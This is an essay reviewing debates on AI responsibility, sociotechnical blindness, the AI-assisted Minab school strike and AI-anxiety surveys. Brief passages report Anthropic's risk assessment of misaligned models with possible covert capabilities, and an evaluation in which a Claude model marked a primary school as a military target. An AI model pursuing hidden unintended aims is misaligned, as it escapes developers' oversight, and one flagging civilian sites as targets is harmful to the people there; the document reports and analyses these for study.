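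*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low. Misalignment is when a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

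Anthropic also describes its safeguards cautiously. Two of the main claims in its *Risk Report* (2026) are that its models are "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities, and that the company would be only "somewhat likely" to mitigate catastrophic harm from a model with a pervasive misalignment that nobody had found.

A machine that is safe mainly because it cannot yet do much harm is a problem for anyone who infers human control from human decisions, because its developers have not shown that they can control it. They are also working to make it more capable, so it will not stay safe unless their safeguards improve too.

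### The robot dog and the responsibility gap

Even if people can't control a machine, they may still be responsible for what it does. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that nobody is responsible for some of the things that learning machines do. He called this the responsibility gap.

Johnson and Verdicchio quote Matthias's example of AIBO, a robot dog. It learns by experiment that galloping makes its battery last longer. While galloping around an apartment, it runs into a small child and injures him. Matthias thought that nobody could have foreseen this, so nobody could justly be held responsible.

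Johnson and Verdicchio reply that the designers gave the robot the goal of saving power and the ability to gallop, and should also have given it the goal of avoiding obstacles. They say Matthias has hidden the human actions and omissions that would be needed to produce a dangerous AIBO.

Johnson and Verdicchio are right about the robot dog. Its designers may not have predicted the galloping, but they knew that it would move around homes and that homes have children in them. This answer is harder to extend to other machines, because it depends on knowing what to guard against. Everyone knows that a moving robot may hit something, but the developers of a general-purpose model have no such short list of hazards.

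Johnson and Verdicchio also claim, more broadly, that people who release an artefact capable of harming humans are responsible for the consequences. This would close the gap if "responsible" meant legally liable. A law can make a manufacturer pay for any injury its product causes, even if the manufacturer was not careless, which gives the victim someone to seek compensation from and the manufacturer a reason to be careful. But such a law does not show that anyone deserves blame, which is what Matthias doubted.

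In *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, the philosopher Coeckelbergh (2019) agrees with Johnson and Verdicchio that only humans can be responsible, but thinks this leaves most of the problem unsolved. Since Aristotle, philosophers have held that people are responsible for an action if they controlled it and knew what they were doing, and with AI both conditions are often in doubt.

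Control is usually spread over many people. When an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018, those who might have been responsible included the software developers, the car's manufacturer, Uber, the person in the car, the pedestrian and the state that regulated the tests. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. Coeckelbergh adds a problem of "many things", since an accident may come from a faulty sensor interacting with software that several teams wrote over many years. Some of those involved will also have an interest in misrepresenting their role.

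People lack knowledge of how an AI system reaches its decisions when its behaviour is learned. The developers of a neural network know in general how it works, but often can't explain why it reached a particular decision. A judge who follows its assessment of a prisoner's risk of reoffending may not know the reasons for that assessment. Coeckelbergh proposes that those who use AI should be answerable to the people it affects, which means being able to give them reasons. Where machines act too fast for anyone to give reasons, as in some military uses, he thinks society should ask whether to allow such automation.

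Coeckelbergh's objections show that "the humans" is too vague an answer when there are dozens of them and each knew only a part, though they don't show that nobody is responsible.

Johnson and Verdicchio returned to the subject in *AI, Agency and Responsibility* (2019), using the Volkswagen emissions fraud as an example. The company's cars had software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution while they ran. Johnson and Verdicchio grant that the software had a kind of agency, because it helped to cause the deception. But they argue that only the people had intentions, and that understanding what happened requires considering both the people and the software. They call this combination "triadic agency". The concept fits the Volkswagen case well because engineers wrote the software to cheat, but nobody had such an intention in the case of the robot dog.

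Johnson and Verdicchio apply the same approach to ethics in later papers. In *Ethical AI is Not about AI* (2023), they question whether adding ethics to a machine can make AI ethical, and direct attention to the people and arrangements around it. In *The Sociotechnical Entanglement of AI and Values* (2024), they argue that values belong to the social side of an AI system, where people's values and their technology shape each other, and are not the sort of thing one can embed in a computational artefact.

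### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a US strike hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. It killed 123 children, according to IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026). EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a United Nations mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

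The campaign used the Maven Smart System, an AI-enabled intelligence and command platform that runs on Palantir software. With its help, American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). That is an average of one every minute and a half, although planners may have chosen many of the targets beforehand.

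The reports agree most about the data. Chennamkulath (2026) explains in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* that the site had changed, but nobody had properly updated the military's record of it. The Pentagon has not released its review of the strike. According to IBTimes UK, the reviewers blamed outdated intelligence, cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm, and reliance on Palantir's system. Each of these, including the reliance, is something people did or failed to do, although the headline blames the AI system.

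The software's role is disputed. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target, according to EconoTimes. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The retired general David Petraeus said in October that AI had helped with targeting but that he believed a human had made the final decision. The public still does not know who approved the strike or what information they had.

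*Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports a later experiment in which the evaluation company Vals found that Claude Opus 5.5 marked an Iranian primary school as a military target in 69–72% of simulated trials. The result has added to the suspicion of AI and is a reason to worry about using such models to choose targets, but it is not evidence about what happened in February.

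Johnson and Verdicchio's approach works well here. Someone looking only at the artefact would ask whether Maven malfunctioned, and might find that it did not. Former officials told O'Connor that AI-supported systems had largely done what their programmers intended, while the people using them may have been unable to keep up. Someone looking at the whole AI system would also ask who was supposed to update the record, who cut the staff and who set the pace. Steven Feldstein, a former US official who was among those interviewed, described failures of human judgment when he said that such systems mostly serve to generate as many targets as possible, and that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory.

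But the case also shows that a human decision may involve little human control. If Petraeus is right, somebody approved the strike. Whether that person controlled it depends on how long they had to check the target, whether they could see that the record was out of date, and whether they could have refused without holding up the campaign.

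## Other sceptics, later uses of the terms, and evidence about public fear

Some sceptics about the dangers of AI doubt that machines will ever match people, while others only doubt that it will happen soon. Johnson and Verdicchio object mainly to how alarmists describe the danger, because the description leaves out the people who would have to create that danger. Most of Johnson and Verdicchio's argument would therefore hold even if superintelligence were possible and close.

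### What other sceptics deny

The oldest kind of scepticism holds that there is something computers can't do. Johnson and Verdicchio mention it under its usual name, the "Lovelace objection". In 1843 Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, an early design for a mechanical computer, could do only what people knew how to order it to do. A modern sceptic of this kind, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, argued in the 1970s that no finite list of symbolic instructions could capture human common sense. When neural networks seemed to avoid the problem, he extended the argument to them.

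Sceptics of this kind have to revise their list of impossible tasks as machines improve. Johnson and Verdicchio mostly avoid this problem because their argument is that people build and deploy machines, which is true however capable the machines are. They rely on a claim about what machines can't do only when they say that robots like Omohundro's are impossible for the foreseeable future.

The AI researcher Oren Etzioni argued in 2016 that superintelligence was too far off to be a threat. He had asked fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence when they expected it. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 (41%) replied. None expected superintelligence within ten years, 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% expected it in more than 25 years, and 25% thought it would never arrive. Etzioni treated anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable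 horizon".

The political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied that November in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They pointed out that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would arrive but not whether it would be dangerous. Russell had answered "more than 25 years" but was still worried. Bostrom had surveyed the 100 most cited AI researchers about the danger, and more than half of those who replied saw at least a 15% chance that human-level machine intelligence would be bad or extremely bad for humanity.

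Dafoe and Russell also distrusted claims about what is foreseeable. On 11 September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine", and less than 24 hours later Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

This is a good reply to Etzioni, because a distant risk may still need early work. It also counts against Johnson and Verdicchio's remark about the foreseeable future, but not against the rest of their argument. Although they agree with Etzioni that much of the alarm is unrealistic, their argument doesn't depend on superintelligence being far away.

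Dafoe and Russell's description of the danger is more of a problem for Johnson and Verdicchio. They write that the risk comes from deploying "an optimization process more intelligent than the humans who specified its objectives", with results that people may be unable to predict or undo. It need not come from "spontaneous malevolent consciousness". In this description, people set the objectives and deploy the machine, and the machine has no free will. So two months before *Reframing AI Discourse* appeared, two worried academics had described the danger without either of the errors that Johnson and Verdicchio blame for the fear.

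The 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development drew a response much closer to Johnson and Verdicchio's. The letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models. The paper's listed authors, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, objected to the letter. They agreed with some of its recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" about imagined "powerful digital minds" overshadowed those recommendations, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*.

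DAIR, a research institute that Gebru founded, published *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots on the “AI pause” letter* (2023). It says that the harms "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems", which is close to Johnson and Verdicchio's view. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* (2023), Mitchell said that the letter's priorities benefited the supporters of the Future of Life Institute. The Musk Foundation was a major donor to the institute.

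Gebru and her colleagues start with the people automated systems already harm. They want regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labour practices. In 2017 Johnson and Verdicchio said much less about present victims and were more willing to treat loss of control as a real possibility, as long as the blame went to the people who had released the machine.

Bender has since given up on the term AI. In the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) declines to define it, arguing that it has never referred to a coherent set of technologies and was a marketing term from the start. Bender also says that scientists who talk earnestly of thinking machines draw on their audience's familiarity with science fiction. Johnson and Verdicchio similarly object to the word "autonomous", but they think better definitions can repair the discussion.

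According to Bender, using one name for chess programs, translation software and programs that predict protein shapes creates the illusion of a single thing that can learn flexibly. She writes that they are separate systems, each built for a purpose. This is true of the protein programs but much less true of today's language models, since a single one can translate, write software and work through a mathematical proof. People who worry about general-purpose machines are therefore not just misled by a shared name.

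In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also reject the idea that AI will determine its own future. They describe it as a tool that people can and should keep under control. Like Johnson and Verdicchio, they think a system's safety depends on where and how people use it. They add a forecast that AI will change the economy over decades, because organisations take a long time to adapt to a new technology and are especially cautious where mistakes are dangerous.

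This forecast gives Narayanan and Kapoor a reason to expect people to stay in charge, whereas Johnson and Verdicchio rely mainly on a definition that puts people inside the system. But the forecast could be wrong. If firms and governments hand over important work to AI within a few years, people will have less time to find and correct mistakes.

### Who uses the vocabulary

Few people seem to have rebutted Johnson and Verdicchio directly. Yampolskiy's survey of sceptics lists their terms without discussing their reasoning, and most who cite them adopt their framing or at least report it with approval. Two studies show how well the framing works when researchers apply it to policy and to the AI profession.

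Krafft, Young and colleagues (2020), in *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice*, cite Johnson and Verdicchio among scholars who want to change how people talk about AI. The paper compares how researchers and policy-makers define AI, using two 2019 surveys of AI researchers, with 98 and 86 participants, and published policy documents. It sorts the definitions with a scheme from a standard textbook, which separates those that compare a machine with human beings from those that compare it with an ideal, such as accomplishing any goal it is given.

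Researchers favoured definitions based on what a system technically does, whereas policy-makers tended to compare machines with human thinking and behaviour. Krafft and colleagues think this difference matters in practice, because a definition based on humanlike abilities fits hypothetical machines better than existing ones. Earlier research had found that city employees did not count automated licence plate readers as AI, even though these use software to recognise characters in images. A law about humanlike machines might therefore not cover cameras already in use on the streets.

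This supports Johnson and Verdicchio's view that comparisons with people mislead. But Krafft and colleagues also discuss two definitions that mention what AI does for people, one of which calls it a resource that can "hugely enhance human agency". They find such definitions illuminating but too ambiguous for regulation. Johnson and Verdicchio's term "AI system" may also be too ambiguous. An inspector can check whether a camera runs recognition software, but it is harder to say where a system ends if it includes social arrangements and meanings.

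Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, mention Johnson and Verdicchio's proposal as one of several ways of framing AI. They analysed millions of newspaper articles and social media posts and conducted interviews with AI professionals, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023. The professionals largely agreed that AI was already having significant effects on society, but they struggled to say who was responsible for the bad ones.

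One participant said that people kept building "bits on bits on bits on bits", so nobody could account for the whole process. Another thought no specific group was responsible, but then suggested that only developers who knew the data could remove a system's bias. Some developers insisted that their colleagues should accept responsibility, but the participants most often blamed the data.

These interviews supply some of the evidence missing from Johnson and Verdicchio's charge that AI researchers overlook the human role. People collect the data and decide to train the system on it, so a professional who blames the data has overlooked them. However, the participants were explaining faults such as bias, not expressing a fear of machines out of control, so their answers do not show that sociotechnical blindness causes that fear.

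The interviews also show that agreeing that people are responsible can help very little. One participant had served on the AI ethics committee of a large international organisation and was sure that "the bad guy" was whoever gave the order, not the AI. But other members were frustrated that they could not make the AI a moral agent, and the committee broke up without agreeing on any standard. Anthis and colleagues did not set out to measure how common each view is, and one of them coded all the interviews alone. Still, the confusion they describe is what one would expect from Coeckelbergh's problem of many hands.

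### How "sociotechnical blindness" became a survey score

Johnson and Verdicchio trace AI anxiety back to a fear older than that of losing control, namely that the first modern computers threatened the idea of what it means to be human. Psychologists have since used the term much more broadly.

In 2019 Wang and Wang published the Artificial Intelligence Anxiety Scale, a questionnaire with 21 statements that people rate from 1 to 7 by how strongly they agree. The four groups of statements are learning, job replacement, sociotechnical blindness, and AI configuration, which covers fear of humanlike machines. A person can therefore score high on AI anxiety because they are afraid to read an AI product's instructions or fear that AI will make us lazier.

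Hajek, Zwar and colleagues (2025), in *Translation and validation of the artificial intelligence anxiety scale in German*, print all the statements in their version. Four of them measure "sociotechnical blindness". In English, they say roughly that the person is afraid that:

- someone might misuse an AI technology or product
- it might bring various problems
- it might get out of control and malfunction
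- it might lead to robots becoming independent

None of these statements measures whether the person has noticed that people fund, build, test and run AI. The first even requires the person to have thought of someone who might misuse it. Someone who shared Johnson and Verdicchio's worries about AI in the wrong hands or with poorly set limits could agree strongly with the first three statements and get a high score for blindness. Only the statement about independent robots resembles the fear that Johnson and Verdicchio consider confused. Someone who trusted AI completely and had never thought about who makes it would get the lowest possible score.

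Hajek and colleagues describe the group of statements as measuring a fear that results from a limited understanding of how AI depends on humans. This is close to Johnson and Verdicchio's explanation of the fear, but the questionnaire measures the fear without testing its assumed cause. The scale therefore classes blindness as a kind of anxiety, rather than as a cause of anxiety as Johnson and Verdicchio did.

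The scale works well by the usual statistical standards. Hajek and colleagues gave it to 3,270 adults in Germany in January 2025, and dividing the statements into four groups fit the answers much better than treating them as one. Answers to the four "blindness" statements were also highly consistent, but this shows only that the statements measure something in common, which could simply be worry about what AI might do. Scores for "blindness" and for job replacement correlated at 0.86, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Stein and colleagues (2024), who developed a shorter questionnaire on attitudes to AI, call the four dimensions "statistically induced".

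Researchers who use the scale do not agree on what its "blindness" score means:

- *Digital Self‐Efficacy, AI Anxiety, Academic Burnout*, a study of nursing students, describes it as an inability to comprehend AI's inner workings.
- *Artificial Intelligence Anxiety Levels Among Healthcare Professionals*, a review, describes it as beliefs about people's lack of knowledge of AI applications.
- *Artificial Intelligence: Readiness, Attitudes, and AI-Related Anxiety Among Oncology Nurses* appears to treat it as misconceptions about AI autonomy and malfunction.
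- *Artificial intelligence literacy, artificial intelligence anxiety, and career optimism*, a study of music students, describes it as anxiety about perceived sociotechnical risks.

These descriptions are incompatible. If the score measures misconceptions, a high scorer is mistaken about AI, but if it measures perceived risks, the same person may have noticed a real risk. Researchers also disagree about which statements belong to the group. *AI anxiety and AI dependence among undergraduates* gives the fear that AI "may make us dependent" as an example of sociotechnical blindness, whereas the German version puts that statement under job replacement.

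### What the surveys say about fear

The scale gives some information about fear, although it can't measure blindness. Total scores run from 21 to 147. The German average was 69.6, well below the midpoint of 84, while Wang and Wang's respondents in Taiwan had averaged 91.4. Hajek and colleagues suggest that the gap may reflect cultural differences and the younger age of the Taiwanese respondents, many of whom may have feared for their jobs. They also warn that people who fear technology may be less likely to join an online panel, so the true German average could be higher.

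Germans with little education scored 76.9 on average, and highly educated Germans 65.5. Johnson and Verdicchio might take this as a sign that fear comes from misunderstanding, but less educated people may also have more reason to worry about work. People with more symptoms of general anxiety tended to be more anxious about AI, with a correlation of 0.34. Some people may therefore fear AI partly because they are anxious in general, a cause that Johnson and Verdicchio do not consider.

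Uğur and Dursun (2025), in *The social anatomy of AI anxiety*, surveyed 1,151 adults with a longer questionnaire that draws partly on Wang and Wang's. AI users averaged 3.50 for sociotechnical blindness on a scale from 1 to 5, and non-users averaged 3.32. People with higher blindness scores tended to have greater general anxiety about AI, after allowing for age, gender and several other factors.

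These results don't test Johnson and Verdicchio's thesis, because Uğur and Dursun interpret high "blindness" scores in nearly the opposite of the original sense, as a sign that people are more alert to what AI does to society. Their example of a "blindness" statement is "People often overlook the societal consequences of AI." Anyone who agrees with that is saying that other people are blind, and Johnson and Verdicchio would surely agree with it themselves. The link with general anxiety therefore doesn't support the thesis, and the higher scores of AI users don't contradict the expectation one might have that familiarity cures blindness.

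Even with a better statement, comparing users with non-users would prove little. Someone can use a chatbot every day without thinking about who built it. The survey also took place at a single time, so it can't show whether using AI changes people's views or whether people with certain views are more likely to use it. And the difference was small, at 0.18 points. The gap for healthy eating was nearly as large, with people who paid attention to it scoring 0.14 points higher than people who didn't, although this result was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

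To test the thesis, researchers would need to measure whether people overlook the humans behind AI, separately from how much they fear it. They could describe an accident with a self-driving car, ask who might have prevented it, and see whether participants who named nobody were more afraid of AI. They could then tell some participants about the engineers, managers and regulators involved. If Johnson and Verdicchio are right, this group should become less afraid of the car and more worried about those people.

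### Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harms?

Many critics of the alarm also worry that talk about extinction distracts from harms AI is already causing. Mitchell told Reuters in 2023 that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have". Krafft and colleagues had a similar concern about regulators who define AI by its likeness to people.

The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this worry in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, drew attention to its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. They then said how concerned they were about various risks.

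Headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about immediate harms. Participants were much more worried about immediate harms than about existential risk, whatever they had read. So, at least among ordinary readers, worry about one danger does not seem to reduce worry about another.

These experiments measured what people said shortly after reading a few headlines, and years of such news might have a different effect. The experiments also do not show how legislators, journalists and funders divide their time and money, which are limited even if concern is not. A parliamentary committee that spends its session on superintelligence has less time for licence plate readers, even if all its members care about both.

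Johnson and Verdicchio's claim about misdirected fear is different, because people can also blame the machine for present harms. Someone who worries about a biased hiring program may blame "the algorithm" and never ask which company bought it or who checked its results. Hoes and Gilardi asked people which risks concerned them, but testing Johnson and Verdicchio's claim would also require asking whom people hold responsible.
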